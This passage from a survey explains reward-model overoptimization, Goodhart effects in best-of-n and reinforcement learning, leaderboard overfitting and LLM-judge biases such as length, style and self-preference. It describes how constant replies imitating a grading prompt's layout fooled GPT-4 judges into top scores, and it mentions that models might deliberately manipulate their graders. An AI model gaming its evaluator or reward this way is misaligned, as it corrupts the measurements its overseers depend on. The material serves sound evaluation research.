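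Finally, human standards can change while the judge and the evaluated systems stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters could choose either answer, a tie or "both are bad". In 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. But among 2024 votes that chose a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

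A judge calibrated on the 2023 votes would therefore overstate how many answers people found acceptable in 2024, even for the same models, though its comparisons could still be sound. The researchers propose keeping some unchanged models in the pool and measuring how verdicts on them change. Subtracting the change estimated from other models' pairs reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 percentage points to 0.19.

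## How optimizing against a proxy enlarges its error

A system can be new to a proxy because it was released after the last round of human labels. It can also be new because someone optimized it for its proxy score, by keeping its best-scoring answers, training it to score higher, or submitting its best-scoring version to a public leaderboard. Optimizing for the score is more dangerous because it favors outputs that the proxy overrates.

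Optimizing against a proxy enlarges its error even if the proxy has no overall bias. Suppose a system writes several equally good answers, and the proxy scores each one at its true quality plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The top-scoring answer is then the one with the largest error, which averages 1.5 points with 10 answers, 2.5 with 100, and 3.2 with 1,000.

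When the answers differ in quality, selection favors both good answers and lucky errors. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that the share of an answer's proxy lead that is real is, on average,

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If true quality and the proxy's error each have a variance of 1, the answer the proxy scores highest out of 100 beats the average by about 3.5 points on the proxy and 1.8 in true quality. The proxy overstates the improvement, but choosing from more answers still raises true quality. True quality would fall only if the errors among top-scoring answers were larger than this simple model allows.

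### A best-of-n example that rises and then falls

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an exact example with invented scores. A system has only five possible outputs:

| Output | Chance per draw | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

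The proxy is nearly right about a, b and c, which make up 96% of what the system writes. On ordinary outputs its error is 0.05 and its bias is −0.01, so it would probably pass a validation study.

Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n draws, so it returns e whenever e appears at all, which has a chance of 1 − 0.995ⁿ. That is 1% for two draws, 27% for 64 and 99% for 1,024. The same reasoning gives the chance of every other output, and from these the averages:

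| Draws (n) | Average proxy score | Average true quality | Proxy bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Up to eight draws, selection mostly replaces a and b with c, and true quality improves. Beyond eight, it replaces c with d and e. The proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is overoptimization. With 1,024 draws, the selected output is worse than one picked at random.

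The shape of the curve depends on where the proxy's errors are. Wahi's second proxy gives output a, which is both the most common and the worst, a score of 0.90, and is almost exactly right about the others. Choosing the higher-scoring of two draws then selects output a 75% of the time, and average quality drops immediately from 0.31 to 0.18. Raters would spot this error quickly because it affects half of all ordinary outputs. The first proxy's errors are harder to find in advance because outputs d and e are so rare.

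### How far best-of-n moves a system

As noted earlier, best-of-n sampling moves a system by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. To see why, rank every possible answer by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, so that ordinary answers spread evenly over the ranks. Selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers:

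KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n answers. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously, so ties don't occur, and is otherwise an upper bound. In Wahi's example, a system that always returned e would have moved by ln(1/0.005), or 5.3 nats. More draws can't move it further, although the formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,024 draws.

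Mroueh also proves a ceiling on improvement. If a score's distribution over ordinary answers has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method can raise its average by more than

σ × √(2 × KL)

For the best of 100 answers and σ = 1, the limit on the gain is 2.7, and normally distributed scores gain 2.5. A better algorithm can't exceed this limit, which applies to human scores as well as the proxy's. The limit is also why researchers plot gains against the square root of the KL divergence.

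### The curves Gao and colleagues fitted

Developers had often seen overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it carefully, using the gold-model experiment described earlier. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter system against each proxy and tracked its gold score, the average score the gold model gave it.

One question from the experiment was what is full of holes but still holds water. Of ten answers, the one a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Scores on single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions followed smooth curves.

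With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain in gold score was

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score first rises, and β how strongly further optimization pulls it down. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For example, with invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 1.5 and the gain there is 0.45:

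| Answers (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.28 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | −0.10 |

With these values, a developer who chose from 22,000 answers would do no better than one who took the first.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000 before running the experiment. The reinforcement-learning curve is a less natural fit because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small values of d.

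Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of data. They found only weak evidence for this, so loss on held-out comparisons is at best a rough guide to how a proxy will behave when a policy is optimized against it.

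Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter system with one of 6 billion made little difference to overoptimization. The larger system started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty had much the same effect as ending training sooner, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

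Collecting new labels during training should work better. If a developer splits training into k equal stages and trains a new proxy before each, the fitted curve implies an extra gain of β × d × ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same across stages, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets the two coefficients using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Random error makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, which affects α. The gold score's decline, governed by β, probably comes from answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length well past the point where it helps.

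A system might also manipulate its proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger models. Today's models are far stronger, and the system cards discussed earlier already include checks for whether a model reasons about how it will be graded.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how their curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K the largest KL divergence the optimized system may have from the original. The best achievable gain then grows roughly as

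√(min{ln M, K})

so whichever of ln M and K is smaller sets the limit.

The proof uses a simplified model in which the quality of possible responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of them is relevant to any given prompt. The first of its two main steps shows that moving the original system by K nats can improve average quality by at most σ × √(2K), because that system chooses responses without regard to their quality. This is the same ceiling as Mroueh's.

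Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. The data reveal nothing about any other response, so its expected quality is just the average. At best, then, a system can find the best of about 2pM responses, and the best of m normal draws is on average no more than σ × √(2 ln m) above the mean. Together, the two limits give

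gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

To show that the upper limit is nearly achievable, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses no more than M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The system then draws as many of the relevant responses as K allows and picks the highest-ranked. For large M and K, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. The same rate holds when the labels are noisy.

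Because of the logarithm, the ceiling set by the data rises slowly as comparisons are added. If σ and p are both 1, the ceiling is 3.8 with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as many comparisons raise it by 37%. Doubling it from 3.8 would take about a trillion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a Llama-based gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Qwen family. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of responses to prompts from Chatbot Arena. They then tried many values of n on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

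For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a curve in ln M, 80% for one in √M, and 57% for a straight line. The data therefore clearly support slow growth, but for this proxy they don't distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. With noise that changed about a third of the labels, ln M fitted slightly better. Statistical tests favored √(ln M) for the two larger proxies.

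The theory predicts that gains level off, but Gao and colleagues saw them fall. These results are compatible because the formula gives an upper limit on what anyone could achieve with M comparisons, while Gao's curves follow one imperfect proxy as optimization continues. Aouad and colleagues recorded only the peak for each proxy, so their results leave out any decline after it.

The proof that the limit is nearly achievable uses a proxy whose score for each response is also that response's expected true quality given the data. Optimizing such a proxy harder can't make the expected result worse, so the gain levels off. A trained network has no such guarantee. It may give a high score to a kind of response absent from its training data, where an ideal proxy would assign the average score.

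### What a gold model can show about people

Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment covers overoptimization that arises when a proxy fails to predict the labels, but not when the labels fail to reflect what people want. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. The raters' labels were wrong, and a gold model can't reproduce that failure because its labels are correct by definition.

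Any mistakes that a gold model shares with its proxies would also make the proxies look more robust than they are. Aouad and colleagues reduce this risk, but don't remove it, by using different model families for the gold model and the proxies. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

*AlpacaFarm*, by Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), compared simulated annotators with human ones. Prompted language models replaced crowd workers both in labeling training data and in judging the results. When the researchers repeated the work with 10,000 human-labeled pairs, the methods ranked in much the same order as in the simulation.

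They also found overoptimization with human labels and human evaluation, where performance rose and then fell as they optimized harder. The simulation reproduced the fall when it combined several simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random, but not when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied consistent labels. Noise can't be necessary for the fall, since Gao's gold model gave perfectly consistent labels and its scores still fell. But a simulation with unrealistically consistent labels may miss a decline that would occur with people.

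### Predicting human gains from repeated ratings

Another approach is to predict how human ratings will respond before optimizing anything. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, do this with a method called PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion). It starts from a fixed set of items, each with a proxy score and ratings from at least two people. Optimization means giving more weight to items with high proxy scores. The predicted gain in average human rating is

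A × √d + B × d

where d is now the KL divergence itself, rather than its square root.

To define A and B, let J be an item's human rating minus the average rating, and let Z be its proxy score, shifted and rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

A = √2 × average of (J × Z)

B = average of (J × Z²) − (2/3) × average of (J × Z) × average of Z³

A measures how closely human ratings follow the proxy at the start of optimization. It equals √2 times the correlation between them times the standard deviation of the human ratings. B measures how the curve bends, and its second term corrects for skewed proxy scores. If A is positive and B is negative, each further step of optimization adds less to human ratings than it would if B were zero.

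Suppose a proxy gives three items scores of 1, 2 and 3, but people reject the first and accept the other two equally. Then A is 0.58 and B is −0.17. Shifting weight towards high scores until d reaches 0.10 raises the share of acceptable items by 0.164. The full formula predicts 0.166. The A term alone predicts 0.183, because it doesn't account for item 3 being no better than item 2. The formula is accurate only for small shifts. With all the weight on item 3, it predicts a gain of 0.42, but the true gain is 0.33.

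Choi and colleagues estimated A and B on 30% of the items in each dataset and predicted the gains on the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits. In three of the datasets one human rater served as the proxy for the others, and in the fourth GPT-4o did. At d = 0.10 they found:

| Items and proxy | Average human gain | Typical error, A and B | Typical error, A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, human rater | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
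| Translations, human rater | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Stories, human rater | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| News summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The gains are in each dataset's own rating units, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The predictions were close, and B reduced the error noticeably except for stories. Fitting a flexible curve to the same ratings often worked about as well, so the main advantage of A and B is that they are simple to calculate and interpret.

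These results come from real human ratings, which the gold-model experiments lack, but they cover very little optimization. The range Choi and colleagues checked ends at about d = 0.10, which a system that starts out answering yes half the time reaches when it answers yes 72% of the time. Best-of-2 sampling normally gives d = 0.19, and only four of the 2,101 best-of-n cases they examined fell inside the range. Gao's best-of-n curves extended to about 10 nats, a hundred times as far. A negative B predicts diminishing gains near the start, but it does not predict whether ratings will later fall.

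The main tests also involved no new text, because they only changed the weights on existing items. In one test, Choi and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs that a preference model had ranked, then estimated the effect by reweighting fixed sets of candidate answers. The gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have produced at the same divergence. That test used a second preference model as the ground truth, so it is closer to a gold-model experiment than to a check with people.

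### What KL divergence guarantees about proxy error

A guarantee that a proxy stays accurate under optimization would be more useful than a prediction. The simplest one limits how much the proxy's average error can change. Suppose p − h, the proxy score minus the human score, always lies in a range of width M. (This M has nothing to do with the number of comparisons.) Wahi derives

change in proxy bias ≤ M × √(KL/2)

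The proof has two steps. When a system's output probabilities change, the average of any quantity with range M changes by at most M times the total variation distance, the measure introduced with the triangle inequality. Pinsker's inequality then bounds this distance by √(KL/2).

If both scores run from 0 to 1, errors run from −1 to 1 and M is 2. A divergence of 0.02 nats can then change the bias by at most 0.2, which is a useful guarantee. The limit rises to 0.45 at 0.10 nats and to 1 at 0.5 nats. A proxy that starts with no bias can't end up with a bias of more than 1 on this scale, so the bound adds no information from 0.5 nats on. Best-of-4 sampling already reaches 0.64 nats.

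A smaller M doesn't extend the bound's useful range far. The average error can't change by more than M, so the bound M × √(KL/2) adds no information once KL reaches 2 nats, which happens in best-of-n at about n = 20.

For best-of-n, Mroueh gives a tighter limit on the total variation distance itself. It is n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)), or 0.25 for two answers. Wahi's first proxy has errors from −0.10 to 0.90, so M is 1 and the actual change in bias can be set beside both limits:

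| Draws (n) | Limit from KL divergence | Limit from total variation | Actual change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 64 | 1.26 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| 1,024 | 1.72 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Both limits are very loose at first. By the time the bias is large, the limit from KL divergence exceeds 1 and the tighter limit allows almost any error.

The size of the divergence doesn't determine the size of the error. Wahi gives an example with three worthless outputs, each with a one-in-three chance, where the proxy scores the second 1 and the others 0. Raising the first output's chance to 70% and lowering the other two to 15% each moves the system by 0.28 nats and reduces the proxy bias from 0.33 to 0.15. Raising the second output's chance to 40% and lowering the third's by the same amount moves the system by only 0.013 nats but increases the bias to 0.40.

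*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known result that, in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength λ, ideal training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(proxy score/λ), up to a common factor. If the proxy overrates a response by 1 point, the probability of that response relative to correctly scored ones is therefore e^(1/λ) times what it should be. This factor is about 2.7 when λ = 1 and about 22,000 when λ = 0.1. Weakening the penalty lets the system gain more from the proxy's correct judgments but also exponentially magnifies the effect of the proxy's mistakes.

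The same analysis supports averaging several proxies. If their errors are independent and average to zero on every response, the loss in true score shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of proxies. Adding proxies does not remove errors they all share, and the earlier evidence on judges suggests that shared errors are common.

In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments on summarization and safety, best-of-n came close to the largest possible gain at each divergence, while two common reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, gained much less. This fits Gao's finding that reinforcement learning needs more divergence for the same improvement. But these gains are in the score each method was optimizing, so a more efficient method also starts exploiting the proxy's mistakes at a smaller divergence.

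### Why agreement on pairs is not enough

Developers usually test a preference model by how often it picks the better of two answers. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) define a model's *pairwise error* ε as the share of random pairs of answers from the original system on which the model disagrees with the true preference. A pair counts as half a disagreement when only one of them rates the two answers as tied. They ask what a low ε guarantees after best-of-n selection.

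It limits the loss in *win rate*, the chance that a selected answer beats a random answer from the original system. Selection can make any answer at most n times as likely as before, so mistakes that affect a share ε of ordinary pairs can affect up to n × ε after selection. The full bound on the win-rate loss, compared with a chosen better system, contains the term

n × ε × ln(1/ε)

up to a constant, plus a term for good answers that n draws may fail to find. With ε = 0.002, the first term is 0.12 for ten draws and 1.2 for a hundred. A win rate can't fall by more than 1, so by then the guarantee is empty.

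Sriraman and Block prove that pairwise error can't limit the loss in average quality, because a comparison records which answer is better but not by how much. Suppose one answer in a thousand is dangerous, with a quality of −100, while the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy ranks ordinary answers perfectly but puts dangerous ones at the top. It is wrong only on pairs with exactly one dangerous answer, so ε is 0.2% and the agreement rate is 99.8%.

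Best-of-10 now returns a dangerous answer about 1% of the time. The win rate still rises from 50% to 90%, because the other 99% of selected answers are very good, but average quality falls from 0.40 to −0.10. If the dangerous answer's quality were −1,000, the agreement rate and the win rate would not change, and average quality would fall to about −9.

Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from the highest-scoring share of the answers instead of always taking the top one. If that share is a tenth, no answer becomes much more than ten times as likely as before, and drawing more answers no longer increases the risk. In the example, the chance of a dangerous answer would stay near 1% even with a thousand draws, whereas ordinary best-of-n would return one 63% of the time. A 1% chance can still be too high if the answer is harmful enough, and agreement on pairs doesn't measure how harmful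 it is.

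## Evidence that leaderboard scores overfit the judge

Optimizing a system against a proxy can increase the proxy's error, and developers have a reason to optimize for public leaderboards because a high rank attracts users and publicity. But a suspiciously high score can have other causes, which evidence of overfitting has to rule out.

### Overfitting and its look-alikes

Suppose a judge model scores a system at 50. The developer tunes the system on that judge's verdicts, and the score rises to 62. People would have given it 48 before the tuning and 51 after, on the same scale. The judge overrated the system by 2 points at first and by 11 at the end, so 9 of the 12 points gained are *overfitting to the proxy*. This is a gain in proxy score, caused by selecting or training on that score, without a matching gain on the human standard. If 0 marks the system before tuning and 1 the system after,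 then

overfitting = (P₁ − P₀) − (H₁ − H₀)

This equals the rise in proxy bias. P and H are averages over all prompts of the kind the benchmark draws on, not just those in the test. A system can overfit without getting worse. In the example, people also liked it slightly better after tuning.

A score can also rise because test prompts leaked into the training data. The system may then have learned answers to those prompts that people would also rate highly. In that case the judge's scores are correct, but the gain disappears on new prompts.

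A developer who submits many versions and reports the best can get a higher score by chance, and this gain disappears on new prompts. One popular benchmark has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points. If 20 versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 3.3 points too high on average.

Finally, the judge may have been biased before anyone optimized against it. A judge that favors long answers will overrate a long-winded system even if the system's developer didn't know about the benchmark. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) accounts for this initial bias. It trained models with a judge's verdict as the only reward and, every 10 steps, recorded the share of outputs that followed a given pattern, were wrong, and still passed the judge. It counted only the rise in that share since the start of training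 as exploitation, which excluded the judge's initial errors.

| Cause of a high score | Same judge, new prompts | Unrelated judge, same answers | People rate the old and new versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked test prompts | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Real gain, but only on the leaked prompts |
| Chance among many versions | Gain disappears | Part of the gain may remain | No gain on new prompts |
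| Fixed judge bias | Score stays too high | Score falls if the new judge lacks the bias | Judge overrates both versions equally |
| Overfitting to the judge | Gain remains | Gain shrinks if the new judge lacks the weakness | Judge overrates the new version by more |

Rescoring a leaderboard gain with a second judge can suggest overfitting but can't rule it out. If the gain shrinks, the first judge probably had a weakness that the second doesn't share, but if the gain remains, both judges may be making the same mistake. Only human ratings of the versions being compared measure overfitting directly, and most of the published evidence lacks them.

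### A constant reply that beat every real model

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the evaluated system's answer with a fixed baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the system's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the system's win rate. Arena-Hard-Auto works similarly, with 500 harder questions and an older GPT-4 as the baseline. MT-Bench, in the version used here, scores single answers from 1 to 10.

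In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested all three benchmarks with a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question. They assumed that a cheater could query the judge but could not see its internals or the test questions. Replies that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The successful replies imitated the layout of the grading prompt, so that the judge confused the submitted text with its own instructions. The researchers wrote one such reply for each benchmark by hand, then improved it with an automatic random search, using instructions from a public dataset.

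| | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best verified model, October 2024 | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6 | 8.96 |
| Constant reply, written by hand | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2 | 7.75 |
| Constant reply after the search | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0 | 9.55 |

People would give such a reply a win rate of zero, so almost the whole score is proxy bias. The length correction increased that bias, adding nearly 10 points because the reply was short. New prompts would not expose the trick, since the researchers built it without the test questions, but anyone who read a single answer would notice it.

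The experiment proves that a system could get a top score on these benchmarks with worthless replies. It does not show how real systems earned their scores, and no developer would release a chatbot that gives everyone the same reply. Zheng, Pang and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, but warn that a cheater could use language models to write subtler replies.

A judge's weakness can also inflate a score only if tuning finds it. In one control run of *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the model being trained wrote exploitable kinds of answers only 5 times in 76,800 samples, and it did not learn to exploit the weakness. Ordinary tuning is more likely to find weaknesses that the system's usual answers already trigger, such as a bias toward certain lengths or styles, since every answer has both.

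### Length and its correction

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested how much length alone could change a score. They told several models either to answer in as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of the time against its own standard answers when told to be detailed, and 22.9% when told to be concise. The detailed answers may be better in some cases, but a 41-point range for one model is larger than most differences between models.

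AlpacaEval did not originally control for length because human raters showed biases similar to the judge's in the early data. After it became a public leaderboard, its creators found that systems could exploit the judge's biases far more than they probably could exploit those of people. The relation between judge and human scores that held for the original systems did not hold for later ones.

The correction estimates what a system's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. A regression predicts the judge's preference for each answer from three terms:

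log-odds of a win = quality + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + instruction

The quality term is the overall difference between the system and the baseline. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's verdicts on this system. The tanh function levels off, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the tenth. The instruction term accounts for some tasks being harder for the baseline than others. Setting the length term to zero and converting back to probabilities gives the corrected win rate.

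Suppose a system is exactly as good as the baseline, all its answers are one standard deviation longer, and φ is 0.6. The length term is then 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46, which gives a raw win rate of 61%. Without that term, the win rate is 50%.

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three levels of detail. In the ranking, an older GPT-4 with short answers rose 20 places, while several open models that had been through preference training fell 8. One of these was a Mistral model from Snorkel that picked the best of 16 answers. Its answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, and its score fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the length bias.

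The evidence is also consistent with a fixed bias in the judge. Training on human preferences tends to make answers longer even if the developer never looks at AlpacaEval. To distinguish overfitting from a fixed bias, we would need to know whether developers used AlpacaEval scores to choose between versions, and how people rated those versions.

The length correction can be gamed too. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. A simple regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large values of φ reduced the gamed score to 12.2%. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length still moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

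### Style and substance

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges on Arena-Hard-Auto for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across four judges, the systems' overall scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with their style scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

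The correlation may be that close to 1 partly because judges gave whichever answer they rated better overall the better style score as well. The researchers' second experiment avoids this problem. They changed their best-scoring system's answers in one respect at a time and measured how much its score fell. Making the answers sarcastic lowered the score by 96%, and compressing them lowered it by 63%. Making an important fact in each answer wrong lowered it by only 13%.

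They then took three versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained on a different set of example answers, and trained them further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. They compared the change in the Arena-Hard score with the change on 19 benchmarks that have fixed correct answers.

| Example answers used first | Arena-Hard score | Knowledge | Following instructions | Safety |
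|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The judge's score rose every time, while knowledge scores fell slightly and the other results were mixed. The sizes of these changes are hard to compare because a win rate against a fixed opponent and an average accuracy are in different units. More importantly, Arena-Hard is meant to predict which answers people prefer. Accuracy on a knowledge test doesn't measure that, and nobody asked people whether they preferred the answers after DPO.

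The paper's figures suggest that people share some of the judges' preferences. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two suites of tests with fixed answers. But the votes on Chatbot Arena also correlated only modestly with these suites, at 0.68 and 0.65. Part of the gap between style and substance therefore comes from the voters, and a perfect proxy for their votes would reproduce that part. This is a good reason not to call a preference score "alignment", but it isn't evidence of overfitting.

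More recent judges are less easily swayed. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with pairs of answers where people had preferred one answer to the other. To test seven of the biases, they rewrote the pairs, adding an attractive but irrelevant feature to the worse answer, such as extra length, confident wording or an invented citation, and removing it from the better one. To test the other biases, they changed the order of the answers, the surrounding text or stated details about identity. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

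Across 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 10.2% of its correct verdicts, the lowest share among 18 judges, while Prometheus 7B, a small model fine-tuned for judging, reversed 42.4%. Extra length alone reversed 66% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts and 11% of Claude's. Accuracy on the original pairs predicted these reversals poorly. Two preference models built on Llama 3.1 8B were both right about 83% of the time, but one reversed 11% of its correct verdicts and the other 23%.

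These rates overstate the loss of accuracy for the best judges, because some verdicts also changed from wrong to right. Claude lost 384 correct verdicts and gained 291, so its accuracy over 4,504 pairs fell by only 2 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1,087 and gained 118. Even the best of these judges are well behind current models. The test also measures fixed bias, which leads to overfitting only when developers adapt a system to score higher with the judge.

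### Judges and their relatives

A judge model that favors its own answers will rank itself too high on any leaderboard it scores. Many studies have reported this *self-preference*. Early studies could not separate bias from merit, because a strong model should usually choose its own answers over a weak model's. Later studies therefore used only questions where the judge's own answer was worse, and counted how often the judge still chose it.

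Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this still isn't enough, because a judge that got a question wrong is probably bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. Their control replaces the judge's inferior answer with one from another model that also lost to the same opponent. If a judge votes for its own wrong answer 60% of the time and for the other model's wrong answer 50% of the time, only the 10-point difference can be self-preference.

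Applied to 37,448 comparisons from earlier studies, this control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, its measured self-preference fell from 49% to −18%, meaning GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own weaker summaries than other models' weaker summaries. Qwen2.5 72B, however, chose its own wrong answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, 62% of the time, and 19 percentage points of that remained after the control.

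The control may remove too much when the replacement answer comes from a model closely related to the judge. The judge may favor that answer for the same reasons it favors its own, so subtracting one preference from the other would hide a preference for the whole model family. On open-ended tasks, other language models also judged which answers were worse, so those results depend on a second set of proxies.

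In a small test by Dubois and colleagues, Mistral Large won 45.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo when Mistral Large was the judge, but only 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo judged and 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus judged. Most of the difference is general leniency rather than self-preference, because Mistral Large as a judge also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo about 10 points more than the other judges did. All three judges ranked GPT-4 Turbo first, Claude 3 Opus second and Mistral Large third.

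Training data can also make a judge related to the model it scores. Developers often train a new model, the *student*, on answers written by a stronger one, the *teacher*. If the judge is the teacher or a related model, it may favor the student for having picked up its style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as teachers. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers, then had the teachers judge comparisons between the students.

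Let WR(i,j) be the win rate that judge j gives to teacher i's student, when that student competes with teacher j's. The average of the two judges' views of student i is

AVG(i,j) = (WR(i,i) + WR(i,j)) / 2

The preference leakage score is the relative amount by which each teacher rates its own student above this average, averaged over the two teachers:

½ × [ (WR(i,i) − AVG(i,j)) / AVG(i,j) + (WR(j,j) − AVG(j,i)) / AVG(j,i) ]

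If each student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%. A score of zero means that the two teachers' preferences for their own students cancel out or don't exist. Averaged over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, the scores were:

| Teachers | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
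| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

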